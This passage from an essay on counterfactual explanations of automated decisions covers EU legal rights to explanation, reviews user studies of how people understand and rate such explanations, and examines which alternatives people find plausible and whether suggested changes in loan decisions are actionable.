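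The judgment also limits companies' use of trade secrecy to refuse access. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the required information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A counterfactual explanation might let the company avoid this procedure, but only if it meets the standard.

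Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists credit scoring among the Act's high-risk uses. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. A counterfactual explanation may convey one of those elements, but it doesn't tell a loan applicant whether a loan officer reviewed the model's output or simply passed it on.

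It is unclear whether she could already use this right, because on paper the right to an explanation is in force before the rules that determine which systems it covers. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment from July 2026, kept that date except for provisions with dates of their own. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX of the Act, under remedies, while the amendment postponed parts of Chapter III. Those parts include the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, which apply only from 2 December 2027 according to the amended *Article 113*.

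## Measured understanding and reported satisfaction

The EU's highest court expects companies to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect, and advocates of counterfactual explanations expect such explanations to do this. Whether they do depends partly on what researchers measure, because the same explanation can do well by one measure and badly by another. Some researchers test what people have learned, others ask how people feel about an explanation, and a few observe whether people follow the AI's advice.

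### Six outcomes

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Why a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding | People predict the model's output for new cases, or pick out the feature that decided a case | Someone can predict a bad model perfectly and get the wrong answers from it |
| Performance with the AI's help | Researchers compare people's answers with the truth while the AI's advice is available | Copying an accurate AI is enough |
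| Self-reported understanding | People rate statements such as "I understand how the app works" | People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms |
| Satisfaction | People rate whether an explanation is detailed, complete and useful | An explanation can seem complete and still leave out most of the rule |
| Stated trust | People rate statements such as "I am confident in the app" | People may express confidence in an app and then ignore its advice |
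| Reliance | Researchers count how often people follow the AI or let it decide | People may follow wrong advice as readily as right advice |

Suppose an app is right in 90 cases out of 100. A user who copies every answer gets 90 right without learning how the app works. A user who has worked out its exact rule can predict all 100 answers, including the ten mistakes, but she also gets 90 right if she applies the rule herself. Their scores are the same, although only the second user understands the app.

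A good explanation can justifiably lower trust. An applicant who learns how crude the bank's model is will understand it better and probably trust it less. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, recommend recording both what people do and what they report, because ratings measure only users' beliefs and opinions.

The rating scales also overlap. Warren and colleagues used eight statements to measure satisfaction, the first of which was "From the explanation, I understand how the app works", so part of their satisfaction score is self-reported understanding.

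### The drink-driving app

In their 2022 experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 127 people the decisions of a simulated app called SafeLimit. The app uses a standard formula to estimate blood alcohol from the number of units drunk, the time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty.

Participants judged whether the person in each of 40 cases was over the limit, and saw the correct answer after each judgment. Alongside the answer, 41 participants read a counterfactual explanation, 43 read a causal one, and 43 read only a description, such as "John is over the limit." Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations before rating their satisfaction and trust.

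| Group | Share of correct predictions | Correct answers out of 80 | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | .636 | 50.9 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | .614 | 49.1 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | .590 | 47.2 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that read only descriptions (p = .003, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Its lead over the causal group was less than two answers out of 80, which could easily be due to chance (p = .245). The causal group didn't predict significantly better than the description group either.

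Warren and colleagues also report a significant trend across the three groups, with counterfactual explanations highest and descriptions lowest, and conclude that counterfactuals are slightly better than causal explanations. But a trend test can be significant just because the highest and lowest groups differ, so this result doesn't establish that counterfactuals are better than causal explanations.

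The ratings differed much more. The counterfactual group's ratings were about five points higher than the causal group's for satisfaction and six higher for trust, and both differences were significant. A neutral answer to every statement would give 24 points, so people were mildly positive about counterfactual explanations and mildly negative about causal ones.

The description group's ratings fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. So the gap between those two groups comes about as much from low ratings of causal explanations as from high ratings of counterfactual ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal explanations, unlike the counterfactual ones, gave people no additional information. The table already showed participants how many units John had drunk.

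Compared with bare descriptions, counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not significantly raise their ratings. This complicates the worry that counterfactuals make people feel better about a system without teaching them anything.

The kind of feature mattered more than the kind of explanation. In the second set of cases, people predicted best when they had to consider gender or stomach-fullness, which are categorical features with two possible values. They did worst with weight and drinking time, which are continuous. Between the two sets of cases, they improved only on the categorical features. The improvement occurred whichever explanation they had read, so practice may account for it.

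Warren and colleagues point out that the number of values a feature can take may matter more than whether it is categorical. The number of units, which took only four values in their cases, came between the two groups in accuracy. A counterfactual explanation also adds less when a feature has only two values. If someone was over the limit because she drank on an empty stomach, the only alternative is a full stomach.

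*Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023) returned to this distinction. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers three experiments on these questions, with 127, 136 and 211 people. Warren concludes that counterfactual explanations improve understanding, though only slightly more than causal ones do, and that people prefer them. The thesis also proposes a method for generating counterfactuals that always refer to categorical features, although it was tested computationally. Explanations that use categories can also leave out useful detail. If the bank tells the loan applicant that she needs a good credit score instead of a fair one, she still doesn't know what score to aim for.

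### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

People might rate counterfactual explanations highly at the end of a session without having found each one useful. To check this, Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, asked 177 people to rate how helpful each explanation was as they read it. Some saw decisions about a familiar subject, alcohol and driving, and others saw decisions about chemical safety. After 16 cases with explanations, the participants predicted the AI's decisions in 16 new cases.

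As in the earlier experiment, people judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but did not predict the AI's decisions any better after reading them.

In a second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked people to make their own decisions about the cases instead of predicting the AI's. This time counterfactual explanations improved accuracy more than causal ones. The AI was always right in both experiments, so anyone who could predict its decisions could also have decided correctly. People may draw on their own knowledge more when they decide for themselves, and counterfactuals may help them apply it. But a significant difference in one experiment and none in the other is weak evidence that the change of task was responsible.

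Prior knowledge affected the scores. When the AI was right, people were more accurate about alcohol than about chemicals. When Celar and Byrne made the AI's decisions and explanations wrong in two further experiments, people were less accurate about alcohol. Someone who already knows how drinking affects people will probably resist learning a rule that contradicts what they know. Accuracy on a familiar subject therefore reflects what people knew beforehand as well as what the explanations taught them.

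### House prices and the case for intervals

The explanations in these experiments gave one alternative value for a feature. Röber and colleagues tested whether a range of values would help more. They randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals (single values) or interval counterfactuals (ranges). The AI estimated house prices from ten features, such as living area, garden size and year of construction. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower its estimate by €50,000.

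The experiment had three parts, each of which measured something different:

1. In 20 trials, people saw a house, the AI's estimate and any explanation their group received. They then estimated the true price. This is performance with the AI's help.
2. In another 20 trials, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. The second estimate is a test of objective understanding.
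3. In 30 trials, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. This measures reliance. Larger errors cost them points, which reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

In the first part, only intervals significantly reduced people's errors compared with no explanation. In the second part, no group was significantly better at predicting the AI. In the third, people who had seen intervals let the AI decide significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, but only when they could see all ten features of a house. When the researchers hid three of the features, every group let the AI decide most of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference.

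Röber and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" for both understanding and trust. On the study's standardised scale, intervals lowered the error by 0.164 compared with no explanation, point counterfactuals by 0.123 and importance scores by 0.097. The reduction was statistically significant for intervals and narrowly missed significance for point counterfactuals (p = .079), but that does not make intervals significantly better than points. The researchers report no significant differences between the types of explanation.

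The improvement may not reflect understanding either. People could see the AI's estimate when they estimated the true price, so they could have reduced their error by moving closer to it. In the third part, people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, and the group with intervals chose the AI more often. Intervals may therefore have made people more willing to accept the AI's estimate without teaching them how the AI worked, which would also explain why they got no better at predicting its estimates.

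VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for intervals in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, which compared intervals directly with points. They showed 252 people a series of refused loans with counterfactual explanations that gave either intervals or points, in numbers, words or pictures. Participants then answered twelve questions related to recourse. Those who saw intervals answered more accurately, felt they understood more and were more confident, and all three differences were significant. Presentation style did not significantly affect understanding.

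An applicant can use a range to answer some questions that a point leaves open, such as whether the bank would approve a slightly larger loan, but she may not learn how the model weighs income against the loan. VanNostrand and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so their results support ranges over points but can't show how much either helps compared with no explanation.

Their study also found that people who felt they understood more, or were more confident, tended to answer more questions correctly. This is consistent with the results from the drink-driving app, because ratings can indicate which users of one explanation understood it better and still be a poor guide to which type of explanation teaches people more.

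### Feeling informed about insulin

Van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations from a fictitious system that advises people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual. The participants did not have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients. Some read rules that compared the advice with an alternative. For example, the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30 degrees. This is close to an interval counterfactual, since it gives a range of temperatures that would change the advice. Others read about two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where different advice had been correct. A third group received no explanation.

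The first experiment, with 45 people, tested understanding. After seeing 18 cases with the system's advice, participants predicted its advice in 30 new cases and picked the factor they thought had decided each case. According to the summary by Warren and colleagues, people who had read the rules reported a better understanding of the system than people given no explanation did. They didn't predict its advice any better, but they were better at identifying the decisive factor.

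So their sense of understanding had some basis. They had learned which facts mattered, which is roughly what Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to convey. But they apparently hadn't learned how to use those facts to work out the advice in a new case. Van der Waa and colleagues say the benefits were limited because both kinds of explanation covered only a single decision, not the system's underlying reasoning.

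A second experiment, with 45 other people, tested whether explanations improved decisions when the system was sometimes wrong. In the learning phase its advice was wrong in 6 of 18 cases, and participants found out after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice. Both kinds of explanation, rules and past examples, seemed to make people follow the advice more, even when it was wrong, and neither led to more correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected the past examples to persuade people and the rules to have little persuasive power.

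Reliance on an AI doesn't measure understanding of it, or even warranted trust. In the house-price study, letting the AI decide usually reduced people's errors, but in the insulin study, explanations made people more likely to take the wrong dose when the system was wrong. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would need to vary a model's accuracy to find out whether an explanation leads people to rely on the model when they should.

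### When people prefer a plain reason

The drink-driving participants were less satisfied with causal explanations, but people do not always prefer counterfactuals. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) studied automated homes and offices, where devices follow rules that their users may not know. They showed 17 people six confusing scenes, such as a speaker that was unexpectedly on, and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation.

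Participants had no clear favourite between causal and counterfactual explanations. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also last more often. They found the wording of causal explanations much clearer, with an average rating of 4.24 out of 5 against 2.94 for counterfactual ones. They rated the content about equally useful, at 3.53 for causal explanations and 3.65 for counterfactual ones.

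People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what had happened and the explanation named something they could do. The preference under time pressure fits the evidence that counterfactuals take more effort to process. But time pressure may not have been the only reason for it, because the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and people favoured causal explanations most in the first two scenarios.

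People may have received causal explanations differently in the two studies because the explanations gave them different amounts of new information. Participants in the drink-driving study could already see the number of units in the table, while those in the automated office study may not have known that the speaker turns on when nobody is in a meeting.

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked a similar question about customers. They used conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people choose between products that differ in several ways, and researchers infer how much each difference matters. Here the products were explanations, and respondents repeatedly chose between a counterfactual and a ranking of the features that had contributed most to a decision. The rankings are closer to feature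 importance than to the causal sentences in the other studies.

In the first study, 216 people preferred simple rankings to counterfactuals as explanations of why someone had seen an advertisement. In the second, 960 people preferred rankings when a bank had approved a loan, but showed no significant preference when it had refused one. Ramon and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to do relatively better after a refusal, because they then describe how to get a good result, whereas after an approval they describe how the applicant could have failed. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to explain favourable decisions with counterfactuals too, but these results suggest that customers would rather have a list of reasons.

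Respondents also preferred explanations with six features to those with three in almost every condition. Designers who minimise the number of features may therefore be giving people less than they want, although liking a longer explanation isn't the same as understanding it. The choices were hypothetical, as respondents had no loan at stake and picked the explanation they would want if they were the person in a short description.

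### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare counterfactual explanations with. Giving no explanation is a weak baseline, because a counterfactual may improve on it only by drawing attention to a relevant feature, which a causal explanation can also do. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues review, several kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, helped people more than no explanation, but counterfactuals helped no more than the others.

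In some studies, explanations have failed to meet even that low standard. Röber and colleagues found that point counterfactuals had no significant effect on people's performance, though they cite several studies that did find an improvement, including the Alien Zoo experiments, which use a game. Their own task, which they describe as relatively complex, required participants to estimate a price from ten features. The drink-driving app gave a yes-or-no answer based on five features, and each explanation changed only one of them. But complexity can't fully explain the different results, because explanations also failed to improve predictions in the insulin task, which was simple, with three factors in each case and two possible answers.

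How closely the test matches what the explanation covers may matter more. Participants did comparatively well when asked to name the decisive factor or answer questions about recourse, which an explanation can address directly. Predicting a new case requires them to generalise. The loan applicant would need several explanations, for people with different incomes, to work out what a friend with a higher income could borrow.

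Sample size also limits what these studies can establish. Warren and colleagues planned theirs to detect medium-sized differences, but the difference they found between counterfactual and causal explanations was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If that is the true difference, a study would need more than 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and theirs had just over 40. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a small advantage of about two more correct answers in 80.

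The insulin experiments were smaller still, with 45 people in three groups of 15. With groups that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation. In the drink-driving experiment, counterfactual explanations outperformed bare descriptions by a little over half that much, so van der Waa and colleagues could easily have missed an improvement of the same size.

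## Which alternative scenarios people find close and believable

Most of the experiments so far compared counterfactual explanations with another kind of explanation or with none. How much a counterfactual explanation helps may also depend on which alternative it describes. Designers usually look for an alternative that is close and plausible. Users may want the same, but "plausible" has several meanings, and an alternative can be plausible in only one sense.

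### Four meanings of "plausible"

*Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of John, who usually drives to work in 20 to 30 minutes but took 40 minutes today. If he had taken less than 40 minutes, how long would he have taken? The answer closest to what happened is 39 minutes, and the answer most typical of his commute is 25.

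John knows that roadworks delayed every driver by about ten minutes this morning. He also has an app that explains his delays. Its developers trained it on trips made in August, when the roads are empty and the drive takes 15 minutes.

| What "plausible" means | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Similar to what happened | 39 minutes |
| Likely on an ordinary day | 25 minutes |
| Fits what John knows about today | 35 minutes |
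| Near the app's training data | 15 minutes |

The last row describes computational plausibility, and the other three describe ways a person might find a scenario believable. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of methods for evaluating explanations, connects the two by saying that counterfactuals far from the training data are unlikely to be plausible.

The meanings are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same alternative. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) defines plausibility as likelihood under the training data. In its example, a service would not have recommended *Kill Bill* if the user had rated *Pulp Fiction* 3 stars, which it treats as more plausible than the same statement with 1 star. If the user actually gave the film 5 stars, the 3-star alternative is also more similar to reality. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*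 infers probability from similarity, describing the alternative as a small deviation from reality and "therefore probable". John's 39-minute drive is a small deviation, but it would be improbable on an ordinary day.

Psychologists have tested which of these meanings best matches people's judgments. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017), in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, had 44 people recall events from their lives and imagine each one going better or worse. One person remembered tripping over a backpack in a chemistry class and imagined jumping over it instead. Participants then rated how plausible each alternative was, how similar it was to the memory, and how easy it was to imagine. Plausibility had a correlation of about 0.4 with similarity and about 0.2 with ease of imagining.

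*Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) reports seven studies with 6,405 people. People tended to find an imagined scenario more plausible when they attended to what it shared with the actual world, and less plausible when they attended to the differences. This is stronger evidence that similarity makes a scenario plausible than correlations between ratings from the same person, which can't show causation. Counterfactual explanations draw attention to the differences, so they could make the scenarios they describe seem less plausible.

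Ease of imagining now looks like a weaker explanation for why people find some alternatives plausible. In the experiments reported in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty* (Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard, 2026), people came up with their most plausible alternatives first, but the later ones were no harder to imagine.

Quillien and colleagues found that people compromise between what is typical and what is near the actual event, so John might well answer 33 minutes. They also found that nearness depends on what causes what. Their participants learned how many berries a fictional animal eats, and that an enzyme in its blood makes it eat either very little or a great deal. When they were told that the animal had eaten one berry and asked how many it would have eaten had it eaten more, their answers leaned towards both extremes. They had apparently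 inferred that the enzyme was present and kept it in the scenario they imagined. Other participants saw the same numbers but learned that eating affected the enzyme, and their answers showed little or no such pattern.

A distance formula doesn't account for why a value changed. If a loan applicant's credit score fell from 720 to 640 because of one forgotten bill, the applicant may see 720 as closer than 650, but the formula will always rank 650 as closer.

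Experience also affects which alternatives people find believable. Goulding and Friedman, in *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, found a strong correlation between how possible people rated events and how similar they rated them to events known to have happened. People may therefore judge an alternative by the cases they know. The bank's model learned from thousands of applications, but the applicant may know only her own and a few friends', so an alternative that is common in the bank's records may be unfamiliar to her.

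### Feeding aliens

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) built an online game about a subject nobody knows, to study counterfactual explanations without the influence of prior knowledge. The player starts with a pack of 20 aliens and feeds them for 12 rounds, choosing from zero to six leaves of each of five plants, which allows 16,807 different diets. A model then adds or removes up to ten aliens, but the pack can't shrink below two.

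After every second round, players see a summary of their last two choices. The explanation group also sees, for each choice, a similar diet that would have produced a better result. In the first experiment, each extra leaf of plant 2, up to five, improved the result, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5.

This rule was too hard to find without explanations. Kuhl and colleagues analysed data from 39 players, and nobody in the group without explanations finished with more than the minimum of two aliens. Players with counterfactual explanations had significantly larger packs from round 9 onwards. For a second experiment, the researchers removed plant 5 from the rule and analysed data from 43 players. Some players now improved without explanations, but those with explanations still did better from round 5.

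In both experiments, players also rated the feedback as more helpful when it included counterfactuals, in line with their performance. But this feedback includes a better diet, which a player can copy to feed more aliens without understanding why it is better. The survey after the game is therefore a better test of understanding. In the first experiment, players given counterfactuals were better at identifying which plants mattered. In the second, the overall difference was not significant, although all players given counterfactuals identified plant 2 as relevant, compared with 57% of those without them.

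The benefit may also depend on the game's format. The journal version of *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which counterfactual explanations made no difference to performance in either an agricultural or an abstract setting. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people learn more when they act and get feedback than when they passively study examples.

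### Closest against computationally plausible

Kuhl and colleagues had already used an earlier version of the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group saw the closest diet that would have done better. The other saw the closest computationally plausible one, which in this study had to be a training example. The researchers expected the second group to do better, because repeatedly seeing representative examples should help people build an accurate picture of the data.

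The analysis covered 74 of the 100 players recruited, of whom 40 had seen the closest counterfactuals and 34 the computationally plausible ones. The two groups' packs developed differently over the game. Contrary to the hypothesis, players shown the closest counterfactuals had significantly more aliens in rounds 11 and 12, though the difference averaged over all 12 rounds was not significant.

The groups gave similar helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, 3.70 for the closest counterfactuals and 3.64 for the plausible ones. The groups also did not differ significantly in identifying the relevant plants. Players shown plausible counterfactuals got 3.2 out of five right, which beat chance, while those shown the closest ones got 2.9, which did not. The group that fed its aliens better therefore showed no better explicit understanding of the rule.

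Kuhl and colleagues offer several explanations. A newcomer to the alien world doesn't know which diets are likely, so restricting the alternatives to training examples can't make them more believable. The closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible because they were more like what the player had done. Players may also have felt they had just missed a better result, which can be motivating. Larger differences may have been harder to take in.

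These are conjectures, since the survey had no question about how plausible players found the feedback. The difficulty of larger changes seems to me the simplest explanation.

The rule in this version rewarded plant 2 whenever plant 4 had one or two leaves, or plant 5 had at least four. Suppose a player feeds one leaf of plant 2 and two of plant 4. The closest counterfactual might add a single leaf of plant 2, changing only what matters. If that diet isn't among the training examples, the nearest training example might also add a leaf of plant 1. The extra leaf makes no difference to the aliens, but the player can't know that.

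The study's design limits what can be concluded about plausibility. In loan or housing data, features are correlated, and a counterfactual near the data respects those patterns. The full data for the game contained every combination of plants equally often, so there was no typical diet for players to learn. Kuhl and colleagues trained the model on a small sample of these data so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. The study therefore tested the drawbacks of restricting counterfactuals to a sample, without the restriction's intended benefit.

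The scoring may also have exaggerated the difference. In this version, the model's output multiplied the pack by up to two each round, so five perfect rounds could make it 32 times larger. Kuhl and colleagues later switched to adding and subtracting aliens because a few players with enormous packs could have skewed the results. Such players could explain why the difference appears only in the last two rounds, but so could slow learning.

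The study also excluded more of the players shown plausible counterfactuals (16 of 50) than of those shown the closest ones (10 of 50). Kuhl and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small and call for larger studies. They limit their conclusions to novices exploring an unfamiliar system, in a game where players can make any change they like.

### Better and worse alternatives

An alternative close to what happened can still be of little use. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) returned to the game with 161 new players and included 158 of them in the analysis. All the counterfactuals were of the closest kind. One group saw diets that would have done better, another saw diets that would have done worse, a third saw one of each after every second round, and a fourth saw no counterfactuals.

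Players shown better alternatives outperformed every other group. Those shown worse alternatives did not differ significantly from those given no explanation, and the mixed group came in between. Players shown better alternatives also identified relevant and irrelevant plants more accurately than those shown worse ones (6.6 versus 5.2 correct answers out of ten). Again, the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the feedback.

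Kuhl and colleagues attribute this to regulatory fit, the match between an explanation and what a person is trying to do. Players wanted to improve, and better alternatives showed them how. Another, simpler reason is that players could copy a better diet, while a worse one ruled out only one of thousands of options. The mixed group had half as many diets to copy, which would explain its middling performance without involving motivation.

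Worse alternatives may be more useful when the aim is to avoid harm. Someone deciding whether it is safe to drive, for example, needs to know what would put them over the limit. Kuhl and colleagues point to an incidental finding in Celar and Byrne's experiments on drink-driving and chemical safety, where people's own decisions matched the AI's more closely after explanations that described a worse alternative.

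### Counterfactuals that people draw

Researchers can ask people to make their own alternatives instead of showing them computed ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and picked 50 images it had misclassified. They told 42 computer science students what each image showed and how the network had labelled it, for example that a 5 had been labelled a 3. The students then added or erased pixels to help the network label the image correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest changes needed.

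Delaney and colleagues gave the same images to four algorithms: the method of Wachter and colleagues, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, CEM-PN, and Revise. The last two also use a model of the data to keep their results realistic.

The students changed the images much more than three of the algorithms did. Only Revise made changes of a similar or larger size. Asking for the smallest possible changes made the students' edits smaller, but still larger than those of the algorithms.

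The students' images were also more typical of the correct digit than any algorithm's, as measured by how similarly the network responded to them and to representative examples. The network's average confidence in the new label was 0.94 for the students' images and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms'. However, Revise scored considerably higher than the students' images on one test of how well an image fits in with its neighbours in the data.

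A pilot study with five people and 30 quick sketches of objects produced similar results. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. Revise found no counterfactual, and the other algorithms changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see.

Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edits to each picture so that they could compare one human image with one computed image. Averaging can't have exaggerated the size of the changes, because the averaged image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it may have smoothed out individual quirks, making the images look more typical than the ones people drew.

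The algorithms also had an advantage over the students because they could query the model after every step and stop as soon as the label changed. The students could draw, erase and start again, but the study describes no way for them to test an edit on the network. Without knowing where the boundary between labels was, they would have had to go well past it to be sure of reaching the right label. It is also hard to make faint changes to scattered pixels with a pen.

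Delaney and colleagues showed that people make different counterfactuals from the ones these algorithms compute. They also conclude that the computed counterfactuals are not plausible, but nobody in the study rated how plausible the images were.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The Alien Zoo result favours small changes, but the students made large ones and moved towards typical examples. Delaney and colleagues don't discuss this tension because they summarise the Alien Zoo study as finding no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds of counterfactual. That summary fits the participants' ratings but not their performance in the last rounds.

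Prior knowledge could account for much of the difference, since people know what a 5 looks like but not what aliens eat. If people compromise between what is typical and what is near, as Quillien and colleagues found, then someone who doesn't know what is typical can rely only on nearness. On this account, players who had learned which diets were usual would begin to favour typical alternatives too, though neither study tested this.

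The tasks also differed. In the game, the model's output decides what happens to the aliens, so players have to learn its rule. The students already knew the right answer and were correcting an image the network had misclassified. Making a badly written 5 look more like a normal 5 is a sensible way to do that. It also fits Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, described in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, that people prefer to imagine more normal worlds. But it reveals little about the network's boundary between a 3 and a 5.

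The students may not have seen the changes as large. Adding rotor blades alters many pixels but only one part of the helicopter. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people look for minimal differences in meaningful features rather than in pixels. In the game, the features were plants, which players could see and count, so a small change for the algorithm was also small for them. If this is right, both results favour small changes, provided the algorithm measures them in units that people use.

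Finally, the players were given counterfactuals, while the students constructed their own, and people can follow scenarios that they would be unlikely to construct. *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* describes an experiment in which people read a passage beginning "If cats were vegetarians". The mention of a family feeding its cat carrots briefly slowed them down, but they soon read sentences that fitted the imagined world faster than ones that didn't. The students' drawings are therefore weak evidence about which explanations would have helped them.

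Few studies have given people counterfactuals about familiar subjects, and the results are mixed. Delaney and colleagues report that participants in work by Förster and colleagues judged counterfactuals from a newer method to be more typical, realistic and suitable than those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. But an exploratory survey in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) found no universal preference for any approach, regardless of how much the approach took plausibility into account.

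A loan applicant is somewhere between the players and the students. She probably knows roughly what people earn and borrow, but may not know what an ordinary credit score is. She might therefore find a typical alternative more believable when it concerns her income. For her credit score, she may only be able to make sense of the smallest change that would alter the decision.

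## Whether the suggested change is one a person can and would make

An applicant may believe that the bank would have approved her on $5,000 a month but have no way of earning that much. Actionability constraints keep algorithms from advising people to become younger, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that the problem is much more fundamental. A counterfactual explanation works as advice only if several assumptions hold, and it can be true of the model even when all of them fail.

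### What the advice takes for granted

Counterfactual advice assumes that a person can act to change one feature as suggested. An applicant told she needs to earn $5,000 a month could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, but any of these may affect her other features. Suppose the only job that pays $5,000 is in another town, and she puts the cost of moving on her credit card. If the debt lowers her credit score from 640 to 620, she scores 10 − 12 + 1 = −1, and the bank refuses her again even though she now earns the income it asked for.

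Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers both income and length of employment. An applicant who is told only to increase his income may not realize that changing jobs for a higher salary would reset his length of employment to zero, so he may still be rejected. If he waits for a raise in his present job, both features improve, and he may need a smaller raise than he was told.

The advice also assumes that the features share a common scale. In the loan example, the closest change was a smaller loan when features were divided by their ranges, but a better credit score when they were divided by their median absolute deviations. Barocas and colleagues object to any scale that comes only from the training data. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of annual income on a scale based on one lender's records, and to $10,000 on a scale based on a competitor's. Neither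 figure reflects how much money, effort or time an applicant would need to get a raise or complete another year in a job, which differs from person to person.

A third assumption is that the features matter only to this decision. Asking for $8,000 instead of $12,000 takes no effort, but if the applicant needs $12,000 to repair her roof, the smaller loan won't cover the repair. A higher income would help her in the rest of her life, so it may be worth far more effort than the loan alone would justify. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a man who wants a new job for its better health insurance. He is unlikely to stay in his current job just to show a lender a longer employment record.

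The remaining assumptions are that the model is stable, monotonic and binary. If the bank raises its pass mark from 0 to 1 while the applicant is increasing her income to $5,000, it will refuse her again at $5,000 and approve her only once she earns $5,500 (11 − 12 + 2 = 1), unless it has made the contractual promise that Wachter and colleagues suggested.

A model is monotonic in a feature if moving that feature in the recommended direction never lowers the person's chances. The bank's formula is monotonic in income, because extra income always adds points. But a model might learn from its data that people with two to four years in their job are good risks and people with five or more are not. An applicant who is told he needs two years, and waits for five to be safe, would then be rejected.

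People may also carry out only part of the advice and then reapply, either because they can't manage the rest or because they hope a raise of $800 will be enough when the bank suggested $1,000. Zhou (2023) studied this in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*. If the counterfactual lies well beyond the decision boundary, partial changes can be enough for approval. Otherwise, the result depends on the algorithm that generates the explanations. Zhou proved that if this algorithm always finds the closest approved input, under the cost measure in the paper, its advice stays the same each time the person reapplies, so they never have to do more in total than the first explanation required. For instance, with distances divided by median absolute deviations, the bank would first recommend a credit score of 720, and would still recommend 720 once the applicant had reached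 680.

However, many algorithms search from random starting points or return approximate answers, and may recommend a different change each time. The applicant's earlier progress can then help her little, and her total effort can exceed what the first explanation required, with the advice alternating forever in the worst case.

Finally, lenders usually set the terms of a loan as well as deciding whether to approve it. Suppose the bank charges 18% interest for scores from 0 to below 3, and 8% for scores of 3 or more. The applicant would pay 18% on the $8,000 loan, and would have to reduce it to $5,000 to get the 8% rate (6 − 5 + 2 = 3). If the explanation mentions only approval, she may think 18% is the only rate on offer. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender decides which outcome to explain, and could pick the interest rate that earns it the most.

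A lender could fix some of these problems itself by stating the interest rate, keeping its model monotonic and honouring its old terms for a year. But its records won't show what this applicant would have to do or give up to get a raise, or what she needs the loan for.

### Approval without improvement

An applicant can also win approval without becoming a better risk. Suppose she works double shifts during the one month the bank checks her payslips for. The bank approves her on an income of $5,000, but a month later she is back on $3,000 with a $12,000 loan to repay. The bank would also approve her if she borrowed $8,000 instead, and she would have less to repay. A counterfactual explanation doesn't distinguish between these two changes.

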